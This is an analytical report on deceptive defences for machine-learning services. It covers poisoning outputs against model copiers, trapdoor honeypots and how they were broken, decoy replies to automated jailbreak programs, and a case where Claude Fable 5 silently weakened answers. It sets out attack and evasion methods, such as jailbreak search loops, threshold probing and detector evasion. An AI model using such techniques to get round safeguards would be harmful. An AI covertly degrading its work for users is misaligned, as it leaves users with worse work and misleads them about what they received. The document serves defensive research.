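If the limit lets the operator shift 20 percentage points, the answer becomes 50, 20 and 30 per cent, and the total rises to +0.1. The copy now moves slightly in the operator's direction instead of away from it, and an honest user still sees "harmless" as the top answer.

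### Why the top label is enough for a copy

Changing the probabilities but keeping the top label correct protects honest users who only need the label, but it also gives a copier correct training labels. A copier who keeps only the label "harmless" learns the same thing from 50, 20 and 30 per cent as from 70, 20 and 10. Each answer is less useful without reliable information about how close the other classes came, but the copier can compensate with more queries.

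Kariyappa and Qureshi tested an earlier defence that changes the probabilities but never the top label. It was only marginally better than no defence against a copier who trained on labels alone. A service that returns only labels has the same weakness. Adaptive Misinformation was more effective against such copiers because many of its labels are false. In the main attack, copiers who used only the labels got a worse copy than those who used the probabilities.

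A defence that limits how far it alters the classifier's probabilities can change the label only when the classifier is unsure. If the top class has probability a and the next has b, the operator has to move more than (a − b)/2 from the first to the second. That is 45.5 percentage points when the probabilities are 95 and 4 per cent, but only 2.5 when they are 40 and 35 per cent. With a tight limit, someone copying the model still gets the classifier's real label in every clear case.

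### Getting true answers anyway

Adaptive Misinformation assumes that the copier can't find enough normal inputs. That may be reasonable for a classifier of medical scans, but anyone can collect ordinary holiday photographs to send to our image filter, and the filter would return its real predictions for them. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that a copier without a reliable source of normal inputs would need many more queries, and that an operator could ban accounts that send mostly unusual inputs. Neither point helps against a copier who has such a source.

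A copier might also keep only the answers that seem true. The researchers accept that an answer's confidence could be a clue to whether it is true, and propose adjusting the two networks until their confidence looks the same. They argue for this but report no experiment on it.

A copier can also reduce the effect of random false answers by averaging them. If a service adds independent noise to each reply, sending the same picture from 25 accounts and averaging the replies reduces the noise to a fifth. A fixed second network avoids this by giving everybody the same false answer. But if the service deceives only flagged accounts, a copier with several accounts can notice that they get different answers to the same picture.

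Honest users with rare inputs fare much worse. Suppose an archivist sends our filter a scan of a damaged glass negative. Without the defence, the filter returns a top probability of about 50 per cent, and the archivist knows to check the picture by eye. With the defence, it may return "violent" at 80 per cent. The system gives false answers when the classifier's confidence is low, which is when users most need to know that. Adjusting the networks to hide the switch from copiers would also hide it from the archivist.

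Kariyappa and Qureshi let the operator set a minimum accuracy for honest users, but that minimum is an average over normal pictures, so it wouldn't protect the archivist.

### Poisoning a language model's reasoning

People who copy a language model train their own model, the student, on text written by the original, the teacher. The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the steps the teacher writes out before its answer, which the student learns to predict token by token. Honest users may read the same trace, so the company can't fill it with nonsense.

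*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes the teacher's choice of words instead. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The method favours tokens that are still plausible but make bad training data. In simplified form, each token v gets the score

log p(v) + λ·Δ(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's original probability, Δ(v) estimates how much training on v would harm a substitute student's performance on some task, and λ sets the strength of the poisoning. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, with Δ = 0 for the first and Δ = 1 for the second. If λ is 1, their weights become 0.6 and about 1.09 (0.4 × e), so the teacher picks the second token 64 per cent of the time. A larger λ does more harm to the student but also makes the teacher's answers worse.

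Several papers from 2026 try to improve on this. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* argues that checking the teacher's accuracy isn't enough, because users also need fluent, usable traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters only a few influential parts of each trace, because copiers may detect the poison. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* rewrites each trace after the teacher has finished it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, students trained on the rewritten traces scored about 10 per cent, close to random guessing. A version that replaced only 30 tokens had little effect.

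These results may not last if the copier keeps training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, know of no earlier study that tested a defence beyond the distillation stage. Developers of language models often follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI said in a February 2026 letter to a US House committee that Chinese developers were already combining extracted data with similar training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

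Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent relative to its normal level. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained at the two lower strengths were almost as good as one trained on clean traces, and better than a model that had gone through reinforcement learning without distillation. Only the highest strength did lasting harm, and it also made the teacher perform very badly. The researchers think that even the 10 per cent loss would be too much for a commercial service.

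The other experiments suggest an explanation. Distillation increases the range of problems that a student model can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes the correct solutions more frequent. Poisoned traces could lower the student's immediate score and still give it useful material for reinforcement learning. The poisoning test used one very small student and math problems, so the result could differ for large models.

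### What the companies say they do

Companies mostly hide their models' reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues report that GPT, Claude and Gemini models return a summary of it with the full answer. They tested one model from each family and found that this gives limited protection. A weak model could use the summaries and answers to write approximate reasoning traces. After reinforcement learning, these traces improved a student model about as much as complete traces did. Leaving more out would hurt honest customers, since a mathematician who asks for a proof needs all its steps.

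In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI trained one student model on a teacher model's exact reasoning and another on what users normally see, including summaries. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the first stage of training. After additional training, it did better only at the largest amount of computation tested and did worse with less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous cybersecurity skills.

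The companies also look for copiers, mainly by linking accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A typical prompt asked for careful data analysis, which is harmless by itself, but Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

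In July 2026, OpenAI faced an attack with even fewer queries per user. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. More than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, about four each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The 2019 detector of Chen and colleagues would have missed an attack like this because it needs 50 earlier queries from an account.

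OpenAI banned or restricted accounts, closed a path for recovering another user's encrypted reasoning, and began withholding output that might expose the reasoning. Tom's Hardware adds that independent researchers had found a way to recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and that the method stopped working after they reported it. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's terms explicitly forbid customers to use its models' output to train competing systems, or to have somebody else do so, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026).

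None of these measures requires the company to give a false answer. Anthropic's February statement comes closest to describing one that does. It mentions safeguards "designed to reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation" without making the service worse for legitimate customers. That could mean antidistillation sampling, but it fits hidden reasoning equally well, and Anthropic didn't explain which it meant.

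In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99 per cent. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the methods as tighter control over where reasoning traces can go, two classifiers that recognise attempts to extract those traces, and faster bans. Anthropic puts the classifiers' false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to rewrite their software to fit the restrictions, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will withstand new techniques.

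OpenAI instead measured how often automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses could recover its reasoning. For reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports.

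Both companies measured their own products. Anthropic's count of the reasoning taken from its service doesn't show how good the copies were or whether the copiers moved to another provider. OpenAI's figures come from a test, so they don't show how often real copiers succeed.

### Where the press went further

Some news reports make stronger claims than the companies did. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three developers of violating "corporate law", but the statement it quotes mentions only Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Asianet Newsable opens by reporting that OpenAI reduced "attacks" from 54 to 0.2 per cent, but the figures are success rates in an internal test.

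Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats speculation that distillation explains the rapid progress of DeepSeek in 2025 and of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026. Anthropic claims that the progress of such laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but the numbers of exchanges and accounts it published don't measure how much a particular model gained.

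In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, considered it "too early" to judge if the Chinese company had used OpenAI's models in this way. In September, OpenAI attributed the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. It wasn't sure that all the operators were connected, and it called the attempts "not necessarily successful".

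The same Tom's Hardware article reports that foreign developers have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A detector of copiers' queries would find nothing unusual in those conversations, because the people who sent the queries weren't copying anything.

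## Decoy answers that let an attacker believe the attack has worked

Operators can also give false answers to someone who is trying to get a forbidden input past a classifier. The attacker works by trial and error and needs a reliable sign of success to know when to stop. On our website, the sign is that the picture appears. If the site refuses ten versions of a forbidden picture, the user keeps changing it until one gets through. The site could instead show one of the rejected versions to that user alone, as though it had published it. The user might then stop trying, and nobody else would see the picture.

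A decoy answer that looks like a success may end the attacker's search early, keep them busy with something useless, or lead them to do something that gives them away. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues described a honeypot meant to expose attackers by seeming to miss one kind of intrusion, but they didn't build it.

### Trapdoors in image classifiers

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, built a honeypot into the classifier itself. The researchers plant a small change that moves almost any picture into a chosen class and is easier for a white-box attacker to find than the natural ones. They call it a trapdoor. Attack programs tend to drift towards it, and the altered pictures they produce then resemble one another inside the network. The defence has four steps:

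1. For each class, the developers choose a pattern of five small squares of random noise. They blend it faintly into some training pictures, at a strength of 10 per cent, and label those pictures with that class whatever they show.
2. They train the classifier on these pictures and the normal ones together. It learns to classify normal pictures correctly and to assign any picture with the pattern to the pattern's class.
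3. They record the network's activations, the numbers it calculates just before its final probabilities, for many pictures that contain the pattern. The average is the trapdoor's signature, S.
4. When the classifier assigns a new picture x to a class, a detector compares the picture's activations, a(x), with the signature for that class.

The training method is the same as in the trigger attacks described earlier, except that the defender plants the trigger. On our website, the most useful trapdoor would lead to the class "allowed", because attackers want that answer.

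The detector measures similarity by the angle between the two lists of numbers:

similarity(x) = a(x)·S / (‖a(x)‖ · ‖S‖)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the signature is (3, 4), a picture with activations (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and one with activations (4, −3) scores 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector would flag only the first picture.

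Shan and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 pictures and the faces of 1,283 people. With a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught at least 94 per cent of adversarial examples at a 5 per cent false positive rate, and at least 88 per cent at a 2 per cent rate. The trapdoors reduced accuracy on normal pictures by at most about one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 97 per cent on average, compared with 78 per cent for feature squeezing at the same false positive rate.

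Trapdoors may also help against attackers who can't be detected from their query history because they prepare the picture on a substitute model. When the researchers trained a substitute on the answers of a traffic-sign classifier with a trapdoor, the substitute learned the trapdoor too. The detector caught more than 95 per cent of the adversarial examples made on the substitute. Examples made on a version of the classifier without trapdoors fooled the protected one at most 3 per cent of the time.

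These attackers all followed the easy route to the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues proved that a picture whose activations resemble the trapdoor's will usually be assigned to the trapdoor's class, but they didn't prove that every successful attack must produce such activations. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for an adversarial example that doesn't.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, broke the trapdoor defence within two and a half hours of first looking at the code. With the threshold set to flag 10 per cent of normal pictures, the basic version of the detector caught none of his adversarial examples. A randomly chosen adversarial example scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal picture only 2 per cent of the time. He also broke the defence without being given the signature. An attacker can estimate the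 signature from the pictures that ordinary attacks produce, because the trapdoor draws those attacks to the same place.

Shan and colleagues worked with Carlini to report the weakness in the final version of their paper. They tried to repair it by comparing only a small random selection of activations and planting several trapdoors for each class. On handwritten digits, comparing 5 per cent of the activations cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90 per cent to 40 per cent.

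Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) broke the amended version on CIFAR-10 in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, their best attack succeeded every time, whereas the defence's developers had reported a success rate of 2 per cent. Even when the detector flagged half of all normal pictures, the attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time according to the paper's table, and more than 99.9 per cent according to its text. The developers confirmed that the examples evaded their detector.

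In both later studies, the attacker had the classifier's parameters, which users of a hosted filter don't have. The test with the substitute traffic-sign classifier is closer to our website's situation, but it used ordinary attacks that weren't designed to avoid the trapdoor. Since the substitute inherits the trapdoor, a better-informed attacker might be able to study it there.

### False successes for automated jailbreaks

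Attackers of language models often use a program to search for a prompt that works. One model writes a prompt, the target answers, and another model judges whether the answer contains what the attacker wanted. If it doesn't, the program revises the prompt and tries again, so refusals help it improve. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, followed 100 successful attacks by a program called PAIR against a filter that screened prompts. Only 12 per cent had succeeded at the first attempt, compared with 36 per cent by the third and 80 per cent by the fourth.

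The researchers' defence, ProAct, exploits the fact that the attacker's judge makes mistakes. Let J(r) be 1 if that judge accepts a reply r as a success, and let H(r) be 1 if the reply is really harmful. The defender looks for a reply with

J(r) = 1 and H(r) = 0.

The defender can't see the attacker's judge, so ProAct uses another one in its place:

1. A language model checks whether the protected model has refused the request. If it hasn't, the user receives the normal answer.
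2. After a refusal, a second language model writes a decoy. It receives a short summary of the topic instead of the full request, which makes it less likely to produce something harmful. A typical decoy claims to contain full instructions in an encoded form, such as a row of emoji, but the code means nothing.
3. A substitute judge decides whether the decoy looks like a successful attack. If it doesn't, the judge's reasons go back to the writer, which tries again until the judge accepts the decoy or the limit on attempts runs out.

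The researchers tried four attack programs on six models with four collections of harmful requests. The table gives the success rates on two of the collections for X-Teaming, the only one of the four programs that attacks over a whole conversation.

| Protected model | HarmBench, without ProAct | HarmBench, with ProAct | AIR-Bench, without ProAct | AIR-Bench, with ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 9% | 89% | 11% |
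| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 13% | 96% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 29% | 49% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 33% | 95% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 52% | 97% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99% | 64% | 95% | 80% |

ProAct was more effective against simpler programs. PAIR's success rate, which had been as high as 90 per cent, never exceeded 4 per cent with ProAct in place. The largest reduction in attack success in any test was 94 percentage points. The average reduction ranged from 11 points for GPT-5-mini, which was already hard to attack, to 61 points for Qwen2.5-7B. But ProAct can act only after a refusal, so it does nothing when a model complies at once.

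Adding a filter gives ProAct more chances to act. On GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming succeeded between 8 and 26 per cent of the time against a filter that screened answers, depending on the collection, and between 0 and 2 per cent when ProAct was added. Another attack program, DAGR, still succeeded between 30 and 41 per cent of the time against the filter and ProAct together.

Decoy answers can make a filter much more effective because an attacker who believes one stops trying. Suppose an attacker makes up to five attempts, the filter catches each one with a probability of 80 per cent, and any attempt it misses succeeds. If the filter refuses what it catches, it has to catch all five attempts, and the attacker succeeds 67 per cent of the time. If it returns a decoy that the attacker always believes, the attacker stops after the first attempt and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If the attacker believes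 half of the decoys, the success rate is 33 per cent.

The published results probably overstate how well ProAct works. The AIR-Bench figures in the table come from a sample of 100 requests. When Zhao and colleagues ran X-Teaming against GPT-OSS-20B on all 3,817, ProAct reduced its success rate from 89 to 30 per cent, compared with 11 per cent on the sample. By default, the attacker's judge and the substitute judge ran on the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the decoys had already passed a test much like the one they would face. The researchers also took their success rates from the attack programs' own reports, even though ProAct makes those programs report false successes, and they don't explain in their definition of the measure how they excluded the decoys.

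The ProAct paper reports no effect on ordinary use. Each of two models scored the same with and without ProAct on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format. On such requests, ProAct only has to check that the model didn't refuse, which added an average of 374 tokens of input and about three of output. But ProAct is most likely to harm honest users whose requests the model wrongly refuses, and IFEval doesn't test those cases.

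### Keeping the attacker talking

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to prolong an attack, whereas ProAct tries to end it quickly. HoneyTrap is meant for attackers who begin with harmless questions and work up to a forbidden request over several turns. It uses four language model agents. One delays suspicious users with vague replies, and another gives them answers that seem helpful but contain nothing they can use. A third records how the attack develops, and a fourth coordinates the others and decides how strongly to respond.

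The researchers wrote 100 hostile conversations of three to ten turns and compared HoneyTrap with four other defences on older models. They measured how often the attack succeeded and how often the reply was misleading. A reply counted as misleading if language models gave it a score of 2 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). The table compares HoneyTrap with the best other defence on each measure.

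| Protected model | Successful attacks, best other defence | Successful attacks, HoneyTrap | Misleading replies, best other defence | Misleading replies, HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11% | 6% | 24% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 12% | 6% | 28% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 14% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 9% | 32% | 67% |

The fall in successful attacks is useful, though on GPT-4 the difference is about six attacks in 100 conversations. The figures for misleading replies are harder to interpret because they measure how the replies looked to a judge, not whether any attacker believed them. The other defences mostly try to refuse, so they would be expected to score badly on this measure.

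A third measure, attack resource consumption, tracks the resources an attacker uses. On GPT-3.5-turbo, it was 39 to 62 per cent higher with HoneyTrap than with the other defences. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues write that attackers used 19.8 times as many resources as in "baseline scenarios", which they don't define there. HoneyTrap also uses the defender's resources, since every deceptive turn needs several calls to a language model. It took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per interaction.

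The researchers conclude that HoneyTrap doesn't harm ordinary conversations, because its average quality scores on 100 harmless conversations ranged from 7.1 to 8.4. But they give no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap, so we can't tell from these figures whether it lowered quality.

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) uses decoys mainly to find out what a user wants. A filter removes usable detail from the protected model's answer, and a small "bait" model adds a follow-up question that hints at more information without giving any instructions. Someone with a passing interest may ignore the question, but an attacker is likely to ask for more, which reveals the purpose of the conversation.

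The researchers report that their system defended successfully on 98 per cent of requests, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-4o's own safeguards. They count a defence as successful if the system blocks an attack or lets a harmless request through. But the test contained no harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

Their other measures are an attractiveness score, A, for how well the bait works, and a feasibility score, F, for how much usable harmful information the replies contain. They combine the two as

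HUS = 2·A·F / (A + F)

Wu and colleagues describe A as a measure of attraction but then define 0 as taking the bait and 1 as ignoring it. Their average of 0.08 therefore means that nearly everyone took the bait, although this was a simulation judged by other language models. The combined score, HUS, is also flawed. If the replies are completely safe and every attacker ignores the bait, then F is 0, A is 1 and HUS is 0, which is the best possible score even though the decoy fooled nobody. The researchers call their paper "a very simple preprint" and promise larger experiments.

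### When deception improves the defender's position

Game theory can show when a defender benefits from misleading an attacker about a system's weak points. In a simple game, the defender first decides whether to use decoys, and the attacker then chooses the best response. The outcome is an equilibrium, in which each side has done the best it can given what the other will do.

Suppose each attempt really succeeds with probability p and costs the attacker c. A real success is worth V, and checking whether a success is real costs v. Without decoys, the attacker tries until one attempt works and makes an average profit of

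V − c/p.

Now suppose the operator answers every failed attempt with a perfect decoy, so that every attempt seems to work. An attacker who accepts the first result without checking makes

pV − c

on average, and one who checks every result until finding a real success makes

V − (c + v)/p.

Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success (p) and costs $1 (c), and a success is worth $100 (V). Without decoys, the attacker keeps trying until an attempt works and makes an average of $90. With decoys, an attacker who accepts the first result makes an average of $9. If checking a result costs $5, an attacker who checks each one until finding a real one still always succeeds, but the average profit falls to $40. If a check costs $20, checking would lose money, so the attacker accepts the first result, which is real only 10 per cent of the time. Accepting the first result becomes the better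 strategy once a check costs more than about $8.

The option to deceive can't leave the operator worse off at equilibrium in this game, because the operator can always choose not to use it. With these numbers, it either makes attacks less profitable or causes most of them to fail. But the model assumes that the operator recognises every failed attempt, that decoys are perfect and free, and that attempts are independent. It also assumes that the attacker knows the odds and the operator's policy, and that there are no honest users for a decoy to mislead.

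### Attackers who check

Checking whether an attack has worked is much harder on some systems than on others. An attacker can easily check whether our website has published a picture by looking for it from another account. A person who receives instructions for a dangerous chemical process may need equipment, materials and training to find out whether they work. By the logic of the game, decoys should do little to protect an image filter and more to protect a language model, provided the attacker can't recognise a fake by reading it.

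Zhao and colleagues tested this with stronger judges. When ProAct could use only one kind of encoding for its decoys, GPT-4.1-nano accepted between 74 and 92 per cent of them, depending on the encoding, and GPT-5 accepted between 59 and 78 per cent. ProAct did better when it could choose its method freely, with GPT-5 accepting 89 per cent. In these tests, ProAct had several attempts at each decoy and could use the judge's reasons to improve it, but a real attacker's judge would not give it those reasons. In a separate test, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 rated 100 finished decoys for how fully they complied with the request, giving average scores of 4.8 and 4.5 out of 5 respectively.

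The decoys fooled good judges most of the time, but those judges were language models scoring a reply, and a patient attacker can also test it. Anyone who tries to decode a row of emoji will find that it means nothing. Someone who asks the same question from two accounts may get decoys that contradict each other, while real answers would mostly agree. Once attackers know that a service uses decoys, they have a reason to check every apparent success.

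Decoys still slow attackers down. Feng and colleagues showed that attackers can learn from a refusal how to change the next query, but a decoy doesn't give them that information until they work out that it is false. An attack program that makes thousands of attempts would need a reliable check that takes little time or computation, while a person who needs only one answer can check more carefully.

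### Sending attackers to a copy

A decoy is more likely to pass an attacker's checks if the attack really works on it. In an experiment published in November 2026, the defence sent confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of a web application. For one attacking agent, compromises of the real application fell from 26 out of 40 to 5 out of 40. An attacker who breaks into such a copy can find files and run commands, which may seem to confirm that the attack succeeded. Meanwhile, the real application stays out of reach, and the operator can watch what the attacker does.

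This doesn't transfer well to a classifier. A copy of a web application can leave out what the application protects, such as its customers' data. But an attacker often wants a classifier's answers, and a faithful copy of our image filter would give the same answers as the original. The attacker could use the copy to find a version of a forbidden picture that passes, then upload that version to the real site. A copy protects the classifier only if it gives different answers, and an attacker can discover the differences by comparing the answers that different accounts receive.

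The operator can instead give a false answer that affects only the attacker. For example, a site can tell an uploader that a forbidden picture was allowed but show it only to them. The deception fails if the uploader looks at the site from another account and sees that the picture is missing.

The experiment sent only confirmed attackers to the copy, but a classifier's operator usually has only a suspicious score or a run of similar queries as evidence. Honest users can produce either.

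### What a decoy can give away

A decoy that has to be more convincing may come closer to a real harmful answer. In ProAct, a model revises the decoy until a substitute judge classifies it as containing specific, harmful detail relevant to the request. Giving that model only a summary of the topic, without the details of the request, reduces the risk. But the model may have learned enough about the topic to include something true, and false instructions can also be dangerous to a person who follows them.

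Wu and colleagues' feasibility scores suggest that this risk isn't zero. A reply scores 0 if it contains nothing usable, 0.5 if it is specific but not enough to act on, and 1 if it gives usable instructions. Their system averaged 0.075. That could mean that 15 per cent of replies were specific but incomplete, or that 7.5 per cent were usable instructions, with the rest scoring 0 in either case.

A successful decoy can also reveal information about the defence to an attacker. Trapdoors are the clearest example, because the attacks they caught revealed the signature. With ProAct, an attacker who recognises a decoy learns that the model refused the request, which an honest refusal would have revealed at once.

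### Honest users who receive a decoy

ProAct responds to refusals, but models also refuse many legitimate requests, as Campbell and colleagues found with students who were defending computer systems. With ProAct in place, a student who was refused help with securing a server would have received a meaningless code and an assurance that it contained the full instructions.

A student who gets a plain refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. HoneyTrap's replies may be worse than an obvious fake, because they are meant to sound professional and suggest progress. A student might apply the advice, believe the server is secure, and leave it open to attack. Wu and colleagues' follow-up questions do less harm to someone who ignores them, but a curious person may pursue them without meaning any harm, and the system would count that as evidence of intent.

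Under the formula given earlier, a refusal was justified in the example when the probability of an attack exceeded about 2 per cent. If a false answer does an honest user as much harm as a missed attack does, a decoy is justified only when that probability exceeds 50 per cent. The flags in the example were right only 8 per cent of the time, which is enough to justify a refusal but not a decoy.

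## Whether the defence may be kept secret

Decoys work only on people who don't recognise them, and some of those people are honest users. Suppose the operator of our website suspects the photographer who keeps cropping and brightening one beach picture. If the operator explains that the uploads looked like a search for an adversarial example, the photographer can object, but an attacker who gets the same message learns what to avoid. An attacker learns less if the operator quietly hides the pictures, but then the photographer doesn't know there is a decision to object to.

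### The case for concealment

The argument for concealment is that attackers learn from every response, so hiding or delaying responses makes an attack take more queries and cost more.

The first premise is well supported. The adapted attacks on Blacklight succeeded because the attackers used refusals to judge how far to change the next query. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on a case described below, gives an example from language models. The UK's AI Security Institute built a program that revises a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it, and the program found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers.

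Whether the second premise holds depends on what else the attacker can observe. A hidden picture is easy to discover from another account, but a deliberately weakened answer from a language model is harder to recognise, because a mistake in code could be an ordinary one.

Information theory can put a number on the difference. Suppose half of an attacker's queries raise flags, and the attacker can tell whether any given query did so with probability r. Each response then provides

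1 + r·log₂ r + (1 − r)·log₂(1 − r)

bits of information about the detector's decision. A plain refusal has r = 1 and provides one bit. At r = 0.9 the figure is 0.53 bits, so the attacker needs almost twice as many queries to learn the same amount. At r = 0.6 it is 0.03 bits, and the attacker needs about 34 times as many. Concealment therefore achieves little unless attackers can barely distinguish a flagged response from a normal one.

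Readers who commented on the essay disagreed about how well attackers could recognise weakened answers. One expected a foreign state to learn to do so within a few hours. Another doubted it, because someone who has never seen the model's best work has nothing to compare the answers with.

### Banning an account after a random delay

Chen and colleagues suggested a mild form of concealment for their 2019 detector. The service can delay banning a flagged account for a random number of further queries, so that the attacker doesn't know exactly when the detector reacted.

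Suppose the detector flags an account's 51st query. An immediate ban would show the attacker which query triggered it. If the service instead waits for a random number of further queries, from 0 to 99 with equal probability, the ban might come after query 120. Any of the last 100 queries could then have triggered it. An attacker who knows that the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison can rule out the first 50, which leaves 70 candidates.

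An attacker with more accounts can narrow this down. If 25 accounts send the same sequence, the detector flags them all at the same point, and the earliest ban comes only about three queries later on average. At the average US price given earlier, the verification codes for those accounts would cost $6.50.

The delay also gives the attacker more answers. Each account lasts about 100 queries on average instead of 51, so the boundary-following attack needs about half of the 288 accounts it would otherwise have used up. The operator could return false answers during the delay, but honest users flagged by mistake would receive them too.

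### Design, threshold and decision

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a writer on military codes, argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Designs leak and are expensive to replace, whereas users can change a key in minutes. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond codes. Barreno and colleagues followed it in 2006 by assuming that attackers know which learning algorithm a classifier uses.

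They were less strict about other information. They thought an operator might realistically hide which features a classifier examines if few copies of the system are in use. They doubted that hiding the training data would help much, because anyone who knows the task can guess a lot about it.

The experiments described earlier support their assumption about design. The attacks that defeated Blacklight relied on how such detectors generally work and required no knowledge of its particular settings. They also did not need the secret value in Blacklight's fingerprints, which is something like a key and which the operator could replace whenever the record is cleared.

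A threshold is as easy to change as a key but much easier to discover. In the simplest case, an attacker who can control how suspicious a query looks tries the middle of the possible range, sees whether the service refuses, discards half the range, and repeats. After ten visible decisions, the attacker knows the threshold to within about a thousandth of the original range. If the operator hides the decisions and r is 0.6, the same search takes at least 344 queries, but the extra queries cost only about 50 cents at the prices given earlier.

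Barreno and colleagues also suggested placing part of the boundary at random. This makes an attacker work harder but raises the classifier's error rate, and they left open how much randomness is best.

An operator can keep the detector's design and exact threshold secret with little harm to honest users. Hiding the decision about a user's own query does much more harm, because the user can't correct a mistake they don't know about. Disclosing these decisions is a problem for the operator, though, because attackers learn the most from them.

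### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard against its use in developing advanced language models. The company feared that other developers would use it to build powerful systems without adequate protections. When the safeguard detected a relevant request, such as one about building the infrastructure to train these models, it made Fable 5 less effective at the task without notifying the user. The possible methods included changing the prompt and altering the model's internal calculations.

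Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It had disclosed the policy only in a 319-page technical document. According to the essay, the launch announcement listed just the three safeguards that users could see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers found the disclosure within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling", and former Anthropic employees also criticised it.

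The next day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces its explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives", but it now considered keeping the safeguard invisible "the wrong tradeoff".

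The effect on honest users is a better argument for concealing the defence than the effort an attack takes. If attackers can see a filter's decisions, they will look for the edge of what it blocks, so the operator has to block a wide margin around the forbidden subject, and some honest requests fall inside that margin. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

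But a hidden safeguard's false positive rate is also hard to check. According to the essay, users' complaints had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers, and users can't complain about a flag they don't know about. After the change, one reader described being switched to the weaker model while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notification. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also caused a visible switch. When the journalist tried it again later, Fable 5 answered normally.

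Concealment also harms people whom the safeguard never affects. If it weakened 0.03 per cent of answers, a service with a million queries a day would weaken 300 a day, but anyone working near the forbidden subject would have reason to suspect that any poor answer had been weakened. The essay describes AI safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

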